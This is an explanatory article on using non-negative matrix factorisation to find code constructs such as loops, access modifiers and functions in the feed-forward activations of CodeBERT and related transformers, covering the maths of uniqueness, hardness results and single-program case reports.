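# Finding code constructs in transformer activations with non-negative matrix factorisation

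## Code models, their activations and the idea of factorising them

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Researchers have long used it to break up images and collections of documents, and since 2020 they have applied it to the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. They hope that each pattern will match something a person can name. When the text is a computer program, this could be a code construct, which is a unit of program structure such as a loop, a function or the keyword `public`.

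### From source code to activations

A language model takes in a program as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser, which splits the text, usually keeps common keywords such as `for` whole and breaks up rarer words. In *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (Alammar, 2020), a small model's tokeniser splits "timestamp" in an XML file into "tim" and "estamp". Line breaks and tabs have their own tokens, and the tokeniser adds special markers at the start and end of the input.

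Two models matter most for NMF on code. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) is an encoder of about 125 million parameters, trained on GitHub functions in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. It learned to fill in hidden tokens and to spot tokens that a simpler language model had swapped in. GraphCodeBERT (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) is the same size. It starts from CodeBERT's trained weights and is trained further on the same six languages, with extra tasks about data flow, that is, which variable each value comes from.

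Neither training set includes C++, although one of the reported loop components comes from a C++ program. An encoder turns text into vectors and, unlike a chatbot, does not write a continuation. It processes the whole input at once, so the numbers it computes at the word `for` can depend on the loop that follows.

Both models are transformers, stacks of blocks with the same design, in this case twelve of them. A vector of 768 numbers for each token, the hidden state, passes from block to block. Inside a block, attention comes first: it moves information between tokens, so that the vector at a variable's name can pick up something from the line that declared it. The feed-forward part follows and treats every token separately. It multiplies the hidden state *h* by a learned matrix that expands the 768 numbers into 3,072. It then passes each of these through a function called GELU, which leaves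 large positive values almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix brings the result back to 768 numbers, and the block adds them to the hidden state. Leaving out a rescaling step, the computation is:

*a* = GELU(W₁*h* + b₁)

new *h* = *h* + W₂*a* + b₂

The 3,072 numbers in *a* are the feed-forward activations, and each position in that list is a neuron.

Feed-forward activations and hidden states are easy to confuse because both give one vector per token per block. A hidden state accumulates the output of every block so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Feed-forward activations are intermediate values within one block. They are four times as wide as the hidden state, and later blocks receive only the result of multiplying them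 by the second matrix.

Hidden states and feed-forward activations can also hold different information. In *Ecco*, a paper on an open-source library of that name, Alammar (2021) trained simple classifiers to identify the part of speech of English words from each of them in BERT, whose design CodeBERT inherits. The two sources gave accuracies within two points of each other in ten of the twelve blocks. In the fourth block, however, the classifier scored 94.7% on hidden states and 84.7% on feed-forward activations, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. The sign of the values also matters, because NMF requires non-negative input. Hidden states contain many negative numbers, whereas GELU outputs never fall below about −0.17.

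### The activation table

Recording every neuron's activation at every token as the model processes a program gives a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. The table can cover one block or several. The code in Ecco's *NMF* documentation stacks the chosen blocks on top of each other and sets the small negative values to zero. All twelve blocks of CodeBERT give 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 rows, so a method of fifty tokens fills about 1.8 million cells, too many for a person to read. Examining single rows does not always help either because, as Barez and colleagues note, individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated.

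An invented table, small enough to check by hand, has three neurons and four tokens:

| | `public` | `static` | `for` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Two components reproduce it exactly. The first is made of neurons A and B, with weights 2 and 1, and has a strength of 1 on `public` and 0.5 on `static`. The second is made of neurons B and C, with weights 1 and 3, and has a strength of 1 on `for` and 0.5 on the bracket. Multiplying each component's neuron weights by its token strengths and adding the two results gives the correct value in every cell. Neuron B belongs to both components, which is normal.

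A component's strength on a token is called its coefficient. NMF searches for such components automatically and keeps every weight and coefficient at or above zero, so components can add to one another but never cancel. The components, scaled by their coefficients and added together, only approximate real activations.

The analyst chooses the number of components beforehand (Ecco defaults to ten). The library then displays the program and shades each token according to a component's coefficient on it. The algorithm uses no list of programming constructs and does not depend on the order of the columns, so a component that covers a run of neighbouring tokens does so because their activations are alike. A person looks at the shading and names the component, for example "loop" or "access modifier".

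### Keywords, headers and spans

How much the shading can support such a name depends on the kind of construct. This Java method adds up an array of whole numbers:

```java
public static int sum(int[] xs) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int x : xs) {
        total += x;
    }
    return total;
}
```

A parser, the part of a compiler that works out the grammar, turns the method into a syntax tree. The method declaration is the root, and below it are the modifiers, the return type, the name, the parameter list and the body. The body contains a variable declaration, a loop and a return statement, which divide further, down to single tokens. A token's place in the tree determines its grammatical role and which larger units contain it. The `x` in `total += x` is a variable name, and it is part of an assignment, the loop's body, the loop and the method.

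The syntax tree is a useful standard for checking components because neither model takes it as input. Guo and colleagues parsed each function to extract its variables, but they gave GraphCodeBERT the code and the data flow, without the tree. Feng and colleagues trained one variant of CodeBERT on tokens ordered by a traversal of the tree, but this did not improve performance on generation tasks. So if a component matches a grammatical unit, either the model learned that unit in training or the unit was already visible in the tokens. These explanations are much easier to tell apart for some constructs than for others.

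Access modifiers are keyword constructs. `public` sets which other code may call the method, and the word alone identifies it because `public` has no other use in Java outside comments and quoted strings. (`static`, next to it, is a modifier but not an access modifier.) Highlights show fairly quickly whether a component is active on such a word. If the program also contains `private` and `protected`, checking whether the component is active on those too gives partial evidence of whether it represents the grammatical category or just one spelling.

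A loop header, `for (int x : xs)`, takes several tokens. The keyword `for` identifies it, but brackets and the type `int` also occur in the parameter list two lines up. A component for loop headers should therefore be strong on the bracket after `for` and weak on the bracket after `sum`. We can make this comparison in one program, but we would need more programs to trust the result.

Loop bodies and whole functions are spans of tokens. In the example, the loop body runs from brace to brace, six tokens by a compiler's count, and the method covers all 33. No word marks a token as part of a loop body. `total` occurs before, inside and after the loop, so a component for loop bodies would need a high coefficient on the middle occurrence and low ones on the other two, even though all three are spelled the same.

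Spans are the hardest constructs to establish from token-by-token highlights. A span has a beginning and an end, but the highlights are separate values for each token, so the viewer has to decide how many unshaded tokens to allow in the middle. If only `for` and the two braces are shaded, the pattern could come from a component that detects loops, but it fits one that detects the edges of loops at least as well. Nesting adds to the difficulty. In a program with one method and one loop inside it, everything in the loop's body is also in the loop and in the method, so the same shading can fit more than one label.

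A component could also match this method for reasons unrelated to grammar. A span is a stretch of neighbouring tokens, and some components track position in the text. Alammar found components for the beginning, middle and end of a prose passage. In a file with three functions of similar length, a component for the middle of the text would coincide with the second function. Other components could track vocabulary. A function tends to repeat its own variable names, so a component that tracks `total` and `xs` would shade much of this method and leave the next one blank. Even if a component did track this method as a unit, it might not mark functions in general.

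The sample size also differs between constructs. A page of Java may contain a dozen occurrences of a keyword, each a small test of a keyword component, but only two or three functions.

### From parts of faces to parts of programs

The expectation that NMF will return parts that can be named goes back to *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999). Lee and Seung applied NMF to a matrix of face photographs, with pixels as rows and faces as columns, and found components that resembled eyes, noses and mouths. Methods that allow subtraction tend to return ghostly versions of the whole face, because one component can cancel part of another. Lee and Seung also applied NMF to encyclopedia articles, with words as rows, and found groups of related words.

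Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They factorised the activations from one image at a time, with positions in the image serving as the columns. In their experience, the groups of neurons seemed more independent and more meaningful than those from a factorisation without the non-negativity constraint, but summarised the activations less efficiently. They stated that the groups explain the network's behaviour only on that image and must be recalculated for another. Component 5 for one image therefore has no connection with component 5 for the next, and the same holds for programs when each is factorised separately.

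In a 2020 article, Alammar applied the technique to text, with tokens in place of image positions. Alammar had first tried principal component analysis, but dropped it because its negative values were hard to interpret. The Ecco library came out alongside the article. In a paper on Ecco a year later, Alammar encouraged researchers to treat visualisations as a starting point for testable, falsifiable hypotheses.

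Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in *TASTY*, a paper mainly about predicting how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. The factorisation takes up one short qualitative section, where they concluded from a handful of shaded programs that language models can identify for-loop structures, access modifiers and individual functions. These constructs range from single keywords to long spans. Some later work has moved away from single inputs. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025), for example, applies a method related to NMF to feed-forward activations from a large text.

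The TASTY conclusion raises two questions. The first is which code constructs NMF recovers reliably and in more than one program. The second is whether a recovered component is evidence that the model represents and uses the construct, or only that the construct's tokens were distinctive to begin with.

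## What the factorisation computes and when its answer is unique

Let *V* be the activation table, with *m* neurons as rows and *n* tokens as columns, and let *r* be the number of components. NMF looks for a matrix *W*, with *m* rows and *r* columns, and a matrix *H*, with *r* rows and *n* columns, whose product comes as close to *V* as possible. In symbols, the task is to

minimise ‖*V* − *WH*‖² subject to *W* ≥ 0 and *H* ≥ 0,

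where the double bars mean taking the difference in every cell, squaring it and adding up the squares. Each column of *W* holds one component's neuron weights, and the matching row of *H* holds its coefficients. (This *W* has nothing to do with the learned matrices W₁ and W₂ of the feed-forward part.) Because of the squaring, strongly active neurons dominate the fit: missing an activation of 4 entirely costs sixteen times as much as missing an activation of 1.

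In the code, *W* and *H* swap names because scikit-learn, the Python library whose NMF routine Ecco calls, takes the tokens as rows.

### How the search works

The search starts from positive numbers, often random ones, and alternates between two updates that Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed:

*H* ← *H* × (*W*ᵀ*V*) / (*W*ᵀ*WH*)

*W* ← *W* × (*VH*ᵀ) / (*WHH*ᵀ)

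The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the multiplication and division outside the brackets work entry by entry. In the rule for *H*, the numerator measures how well a component matches the real activations on a token, and the denominator how well it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction has too little of the component, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows.

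Suppose there is only one component, its weights are (2, 1, 1), the activations on `public` are also (2, 1, 1), and the coefficient is currently 0.5. The top of the fraction is 2×2 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 6 and the bottom is 6 × 0.5 = 3, so one update doubles the coefficient to 1, the correct value. With several components, the coefficients depend on one another and the search takes many rounds.

The update rules come from gradient descent, which reduces an error in small steps. An ordinary step would add η(*W*ᵀ*V* − *W*ᵀ*WH*) to *H*, and the subtraction could make an entry negative. Lee and Seung instead set the step size η separately for each entry, to *H* / (*W*ᵀ*WH*). The subtracted term then equals *H* and cancels the existing *H*, so the step multiplies each entry by a ratio of non-negative numbers and keeps it non-negative. As a side effect, an entry that reaches exactly zero stays zero.

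Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one update to the next, but it can stop falling well above its lowest possible value. If either *W* or *H* is held fixed, every local minimum for the other is also a global minimum, but this is not true when both are optimised together. Vandaele (2026) explains in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the standard algorithms are local methods that at best reach a stationary point, where no small allowed change reduces the error to first order. Scikit-learn's default algorithm, which adjusts entries one at a time, has the same limitation. Two starting points can therefore give different components. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but using only one seed hides this variation.

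### Why additive parts are easier to read

Readability is the reason for accepting a harder problem. Take invented activations of three neurons on four Java keywords:

| | `public` | `static` | `for` | `while` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Alammar tried before NMF, subtracts each neuron's average and describes the differences that remain. The averages here are 1.5, 1 and 1.5. A single component, (1, 0, −1), accounts for all the remaining differences, with a coefficient of ½ on the two modifiers and −½ on the two loop keywords. This description is exact and compact, but it represents a loop keyword as the average keyword minus half of that component, and no group of neurons stands for loops.

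NMF can return the components (2, 1, 1), which is active only on `public` and `static`, and (1, 1, 2), which is active only on `for` and `while`. Each component is a group of neurons that is either absent or present to some degree. Components never cancel, so darker shading always means the group is more strongly present.

PCA offers two guarantees that NMF does not. It uses the singular value decomposition, which gives the best possible approximation for any number of components, as Vandaele notes. The answer is also unique, apart from the signs, unless two components account for the same amount of the data.

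### One table, several exact answers

The pair (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) reproduces the table with zero error, but so do other pairs. Four of them are:

| Components | Coefficients on `public` and `static` | Coefficients on `for` and `while` | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Modifiers; loop keywords |
| (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) | ⅔ and ⅓ | ⅓ and ⅔ | Two patterns that every keyword mixes |
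| (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2) | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 | Modifiers; keywords in general |
| (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 3) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | Keywords in general; loop keywords |

For example, ⅔ × (3, 1, 0) + ⅓ × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1), which is the column for `public`. These two components would both be active on all four words, and a viewer might not name either of them. With (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), the viewer would probably report a component for modifiers and another for keywords of any kind. The model's activations and the squared error are the same in each case, so neither can be used to choose between the readings.

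The alternatives exist because non-negativity allows components outside the range of the data. Every column in the table has the form (*x*, 1, 3 − *x*), with *x* = 2 for the modifiers and *x* = 1 for the loop keywords, while any *x* from 0 to 3 keeps the entries non-negative. Two components of this form can reproduce the columns if both data values lie between their values of *x*, so one component can have any *x* from 2 to 3 and the other any *x* from 0 to 1. The four pairs above use the endpoints of these ranges, and there are infinitely many others in between.

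If the activations are instead (3, 1, 0) on the modifiers and (0, 1, 3) on the loop keywords, the data points move to *x* = 3 and *x* = 0, the ends of the permitted range, and the components must be there too. Neuron C has zero activation on `public`, so no component that is active on `public` can contain neuron C, and (3, 1, 0) is the only pattern of the required form without it. The same argument with neuron A shows that the other component must be (0, 1, 3). The small table in the previous section, which has zeros for neurons A and C, also has a unique factorisation.

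We call a factorisation unique if its components can only be reordered or rescaled, for example by doubling a component's neuron weights and halving its coefficients. The formal definition in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) allows the same two changes. Neither affects which tokens a component covers. But because components can be rescaled, a coefficient of 0.8 on one is not necessarily stronger than 0.4 on another, unless the analyst has put them on a common scale.

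### Conditions for a single answer

Donoho and Stodden (2003) describe this geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Each token is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' activations. The components are the edges of a cone that must contain every point and stay in the region where no coordinate is negative. If the points reach the boundary of that region in enough places, only one cone fits. They identified image collections for which only one cone fits, requiring separated support, meaning that each part has a pixel of its own, and factorial sampling, meaning that the parts occur in every possible combination.

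A related condition, separability, is easier to apply to an activation table. The factorisation is unique if each component has at least one neuron that belongs to no other component and at least one token on which no other component is active. In the first keyword table, the components (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) are each active on tokens where the other is not, but they share all their neurons. The components (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) each have a neuron that the other lacks, A and C respectively, but both are active on every token. Only the changed table meets both requirements. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), most data sets do not meet them.

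Huang and colleagues found a weaker requirement in 2014, which they called "sufficiently scattered". With three components, we can scale each token's three coefficients to add up to 1 and plot the token in a triangle. Separability requires a token at every corner, while the sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the outline around all the tokens contain the circle that touches the triangle's three sides. Six tokens that each mix two components in a ratio of 3 to 1, one for each ordered pair, would be enough, even though none of them is at a corner.

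For *r* components the circle becomes a cone. As *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) sets it out, non-negative combinations of the tokens' coefficient vectors must cover every vector *x* for which

*x*₁ + … + *x*ᵣ ≥ √(*r* − 1) × ‖*x*‖,

and a further clause excludes borderline cases. For two components this is the same as separability. If both the coefficients and the neuron weights are sufficiently scattered, and *r* equals the rank of *V* (the number of independent patterns in its columns), the exact factorisation is unique.

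Researchers differ on how often real data meet this condition. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) predicts that many data sets will, because the cone shrinks quickly as the number of components grows. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) argues that it is harder for both matrices to meet the condition at once, because the coefficients are usually sparse enough but the other matrix has too few zeros in many applications. For code models, the neuron matrix is therefore more likely to fail the condition. Whether it does depends on whether the neuron groups behind different constructs overlap almost completely or have members of their own.

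Nested constructs can be factorised in more than one way. Suppose a model adds a pattern *p* to its activations on every token of a method, and a further pattern *q* on every token of a loop inside it. The method's tokens then have activations *p* outside the loop and *p* + *q* inside it. The components *p* and *q* describe this correctly, with *p* covering the whole method. But the components *p* and *p* + *q* fit just as well, and then *p* covers only the part of the method outside the loop. The same ambiguity can arise whenever the tokens of one component all lie within those of another. Collecting more Java would not prevent it, because Java loops occur only inside methods and similar blocks.

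The trade leaves the loop component's tokens unchanged but adds some of the method's pattern to its neuron group. The method component keeps its neurons but loses tokens in the loop, so its shading has a gap there. The shading of an inner construct, such as a keyword, is therefore more trustworthy than that of a function that encloses other constructs.

A similar problem occurs with images. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, factorised Swimmer, a set of 256 small pictures of a backbone with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Seventeen parts, the backbone and sixteen limb positions, reproduce the pictures exactly. With 16 or 17 components, the factorisation recovered the limbs but divided the backbone among them in proportions that depended on the random seed. The backbone is in every picture,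 so nothing in the data separates it from the limbs. By the same reasoning, a pattern present on every token of a file, such as one for Java or for the file's only method, can be divided among the other components in more than one way.

All these theorems assume that *V* equals *WH* exactly. For real activations the equality is only approximate, since a table for fifty tokens will usually have rank fifty, not ten. Khalafyan and colleagues point out that the known classes of data with unique factorisations are not preserved under small perturbations. In practice, the analyst therefore has a range of factorisations with almost equal errors and has to measure how much they differ.

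### Why no algorithm settles the matter

No known algorithm finds the lowest error quickly on every input. Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that exact NMF is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem quickly on every input.

The proof uses the same geometry as the keyword example. With three components, the permitted range becomes a region in the plane, and the task is to find a triangle inside that region that contains all the data points. Vavasis took a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and four data points: (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles fit: one has the left side of the square as an edge and its tip at (1, ½), and the other is its mirror image. Vavasis used the choice between the two triangles to represent true or false, and combined such squares so that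 finding a factorisation would solve a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard.

In the keyword table we can move gradually from one exact factorisation to another, but the square has two separate solutions. A search that has settled on one triangle has no gradual path to the other through exact factorisations. More generally, *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of all factorisations of a single table can be arbitrarily complicated.

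Keeping the number of components small only partly helps. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, showed that for any fixed number of components *r*, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an exact factorisation exists. Moitra later reduced the running time to the table's size raised to a power of order *r*², which is still a power of order one hundred for ten components. For real activations, the task is instead to find the best approximation, and Vandaele proved in October 2026 that this is NP-hard even for two components. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of the same conclusion the month before. These are worst-case results, and a table from CodeBERT may well be easier, but an analyst looking at a finished run has no practical way to tell whether a better factorisation was available.

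### The number of components

The analyst's choice of *r* also determines which constructs can appear. With one component, the best fit to the first keyword table assigns the average column, (1.5, 1, 1.5), to all four words. This fit captures about 92% of the table's sum of squares but does not distinguish modifiers from loops. A low error therefore does not mean that the components represent the constructs of interest, because these may account for only a small part of the activity.

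Too many components can instead separate tokens that have the same activations. With three, NMF can give `public` and `static` a component each, both with weights (2, 1, 1), and use the third for loops. The error is zero and each modifier seems to have its own detector, although the activations on the two words are identical. At the extreme of one component per token, the factorisation is always exact and gives no information about how tokens are related. Using ten components for a snippet of twenty tokens partly has this problem, since each component covers only two tokens on average.

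Adding a component in NMF can also change all the others, because the factorisation is solved again for the new *r*, whereas PCA keeps its earlier components. A loop component at *r* = 6 might split into `for` and `while` at *r* = 10, or merge into a general keyword component at *r* = 3. A report that NMF found a construct therefore applies only to the values of *r* that the analyst tried.

Khalafyan and colleagues proposed choosing the number of components, *r*, by increasing it until, for every pixel of every image, at least one component predicts the pixel more strongly than the image itself does and at least one predicts it more weakly. This rule gave 14, 26 and 30 components on three image collections, and the components found with *r* near those values were stable against noise and changes of seed. For Swimmer the rule gave 14 components, fewer than the 17 true parts, so even a stable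 set of components can be incomplete.

### What to do with negative values

Ordinary NMF cannot reproduce negative numbers, and analysts have three main ways of dealing with them.

Clipping sets negative activations to zero. For CodeBERT's feed-forward activations, this changes each cell only slightly, because GELU's negative outputs are so close to zero. Clipping also helps by creating exact zeros, which bring the data closer to the boundary that the uniqueness conditions require. However, it discards any information in the small negative values.

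Clipping would do far more damage to hidden states and to the activations of many newer models, whose feed-forward parts multiply two signals together and can produce large negative values. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through its negative activations, so clipping would erase its contribution before the factorisation began.

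Semi-NMF keeps the negative values. It requires only the coefficients *H* to be non-negative and lets the neuron weights *W* have either sign. Ding and colleagues introduced it in 2010 with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. With *H* fixed, the best *W* has a direct formula:

*W* = *VH*ᵀ(*HH*ᵀ)⁻¹

With *W* fixed, a multiplicative rule updates *H*:

*H* ← *H* × √( ([*W*ᵀ*V*]⁺ + [*W*ᵀ*W*]⁻*H*) / ([*W*ᵀ*V*]⁻ + [*W*ᵀ*W*]⁺*H*) )

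Here [ ]⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and replaces the rest with zeros, and [ ]⁻ does the same for the negative entries but drops their minus signs. Every term is non-negative, so the coefficients stay non-negative. They are still easy to display, since a component is either present on a token or absent. But two components can now cancel on a neuron, so we can no longer read a component as a simple group of active neurons.

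Semi-NMF's answers are also less often unique. The keyword table with columns (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) has only one NMF answer, but Semi-NMF can also use the components (4, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 4), with coefficients of ⅘ and ⅕ on the modifiers and ⅕ and ⅘ on the loop keywords. Semi-NMF with two or more components never has a unique answer unless the analyst adds another constraint, because we can always mix the rows of *H* in positive proportions, which keeps them non-negative, and undo the mixing in *W*, which can have negative entries.

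Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) added such a constraint in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (previously titled *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*). They kept a fixed percentage of each component's neuron weights, those largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. This favours small neuron groups over mixtures but does not guarantee a unique answer. They chose Semi-NMF because feed-forward activations in current models often include both positive and negative values. The later discussion of interventions covers their tests on language models.

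The third approach changes the shape of the factorisation as well as the signs. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied non-negative sparse coding to the hidden states of a twelve-layer BERT model. They wrote each hidden state *x* as

*x* = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0,

where the columns of Φ are components with entries of either sign, α holds the coefficients and ε is a small remainder. There are typically more components than the hidden state has dimensions, which would be useless in plain NMF because a perfect fit would be trivial. Sparse coding avoids this by letting only a few components be active on each token. Yun and colleagues also learned one set of components from many texts and all layers, so that a component has the same identity wherever it appears.

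One component had its highest coefficients on the word "left" in all its meanings at the input layer, but by layer 4 only on "left" as a form of the verb "leave". Using this coefficient alone at layer 4, a simple classifier separated the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a BERT model that Yun and colleagues had trained to label parts of speech. Since the spelling never changed, the component must have responded to context. Another component marked conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layers 4 and 6, brackets and numbers were enough to trigger it, and the full pattern emerged only at layer 8. The layer an analyst chooses can therefore determine whether a component appears to detect punctuation or structure.

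Yun and colleagues' method keeps sign information and allows comparison between texts. Its components are directions in the hidden state, so they no longer correspond to neurons. It also needs a large collection of text, whereas NMF can be applied to a single program.

### When a concept is a group of neurons

However negative values are handled, factorising feed-forward activations assumes that each concept corresponds to a fixed pattern over neurons, and that when two concepts occur together their patterns add up. The second assumption can fail inside a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 by default, and rises by 1 with evidence of a loop and by 1 with evidence of a private method. Either one alone brings the input to 0, where GELU returns 0, but both together bring it to 1, where GELU returns about 0.84. No sum of a loop pattern and a private-method pattern can reproduce this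 neuron's output, so NMF would need another component for the combination or would leave the activation unexplained.

The assumption of a fixed neuron group has been disputed for longer. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are a poor unit for understanding a model because so many are polysemantic, meaning that they show the mixed responses mentioned earlier. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from this view and describes each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. If every neuron serves many concepts, few NMF components have neurons to themselves, so the neuron side of the uniqueness conditions is unlikely to hold.

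In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argued that much apparent mixing is a neuron gradually extending to neighbouring cases. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

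More systematic studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a larger Qwen model and found that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, although some are truly polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. NMF searches for roughly this arrangement, in which a group of neurons with related roles represents a concept.

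Theoretical work also supports factorising feed-forward activations instead of hidden states. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the hidden state, which must carry a lot of information in few dimensions, but not among feed-forward neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that these neurons form as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations into a large dictionary of features.

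It is less clear how far this carries over to CodeBERT. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. CodeBERT has less than half as many parameters as that smallest model. If the trend holds for smaller models, CodeBERT's activity on each token is spread over a larger share of its neurons, and separate constructs are more likely to overlap.

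When NMF is applied to a single program, however, overlap between the neurons for different concepts matters only if those concepts occur in that program. A neuron that responds to both loop keywords and recipes responds only to the loop keywords in a Java file. NMF could then recover a well-separated group of neurons that an analyst could correctly label "loop" for that file, even if the same neurons respond to something else in other text.

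## Single-program case reports: XML tags, access modifiers, loops and functions

The claim that NMF finds code constructs is based on pictures of single files, namely an XML example from Alammar's 2020 article and the handful of programs that Moudgalya and colleagues examined. How the software produces these pictures partly determines whether they support the names the researchers gave the components.

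### How Ecco makes a picture

The analyst loads a model with activation recording enabled and passes it one tokenized text. According to the documentation of Ecco's *Language Model* class, the model runs once over the text while hooks, small functions attached to the network, copy the activations from one layer in each block. A configuration file names this layer for each kind of model. For BERT, the layer holds the feed-forward activations.

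The NMF code in Ecco then goes through these steps:

1. It builds the activation table from the chosen blocks and clips negative values to zero.
2. If the analyst has asked for more components than there are tokens, it lowers the number of components to the number of tokens.
3. It runs scikit-learn's NMF from random starting values, always with seed 0 and for at most 500 rounds.
4. It draws a small line graph of each component's coefficients along the text. Pointing at a graph shades the tokens.

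The fixed seed makes a figure repeatable but hides how much the components vary between seeds. The function has no seed parameter, so an analyst has to edit the code or call scikit-learn directly to try another one.

The drawing uses only the coefficients, so it doesn't show which neurons belong to a component, although the analyst can retrieve the neuron weights from the fitted scikit-learn object. This is a serious omission when the table covers all twelve blocks of CodeBERT. The column for `public` then holds 3,072 values from each block, but a component has a single coefficient for the whole column. The drawing therefore doesn't show whether the component's neurons are spread over all the blocks or are nearly all in the first, where the model has had little chance to use context.

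A simple check is to calculate how much of a component's weight lies in each block:

share of block *b* = (sum of *w*² over the neurons in block *b*) / (sum of *w*² over all neurons),

where *w* is a neuron's weight in the component. If the first two blocks held 90% of a supposed loop component, it would more likely be tracking the word `for` than the structure around it. Moudgalya and colleagues do not report such shares, so their all-block pictures leave both possibilities open.

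Ecco can also put several texts into one table. It adds the second text's tokens as columns after those of the first, so each component has the same neuron group in both texts. This would have been a natural way to compare programs in different languages.

### Ten components for an XML file

Alammar's 2020 article used DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the text generator GPT-2 with six blocks and 18,432 feed-forward neurons. The input was a file in XML, a format that labels pieces of data with tags, as in `<title>News</title>`. Alammar asked for ten components, and these covered new lines, tag labels, indentation, brackets and the text inside tags. Another component was active on the first token.

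Most of these categories can be identified from the tokens alone. New lines, indentation and brackets have their own tokens, so a component can cover them without information about the surrounding file. The text inside tags seems harder to identify, because both it and many tag labels consist of ordinary words. Telling whether "title" is a label or part of a headline seems to require context.

However, GPT-2's tokeniser already partly distinguishes tag labels from ordinary words. It attaches a space to the word that follows, so "title" in the middle of a sentence is a different token from "title" directly after a bracket. Because most words in running text have the space and most tag labels do not, a component could separate the two fairly well without representing tags at all.

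None of the categories Alammar listed is a whole XML element, from opening tag to closing tag. An element is the XML counterpart of a loop or a function because it is a span that can contain other spans. The XML example is good evidence that NMF can sort the tokens of a structured file into sensible kinds, but no evidence about spans.

### The component for the first token

In DistilGPT2, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The activations on the first token are therefore the same whatever follows it, so a component that is active only on that token cannot reflect the structure of the file.

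Research on larger language models may explain why a single token would take up a whole component. A few numbers in the first token's hidden state often become far larger than those of other tokens. These are called massive activations. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), they arise after certain feed-forward parts, persist through the middle blocks, and sometimes affect other tokens that carry little meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after the block where they emerge, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction for every input.

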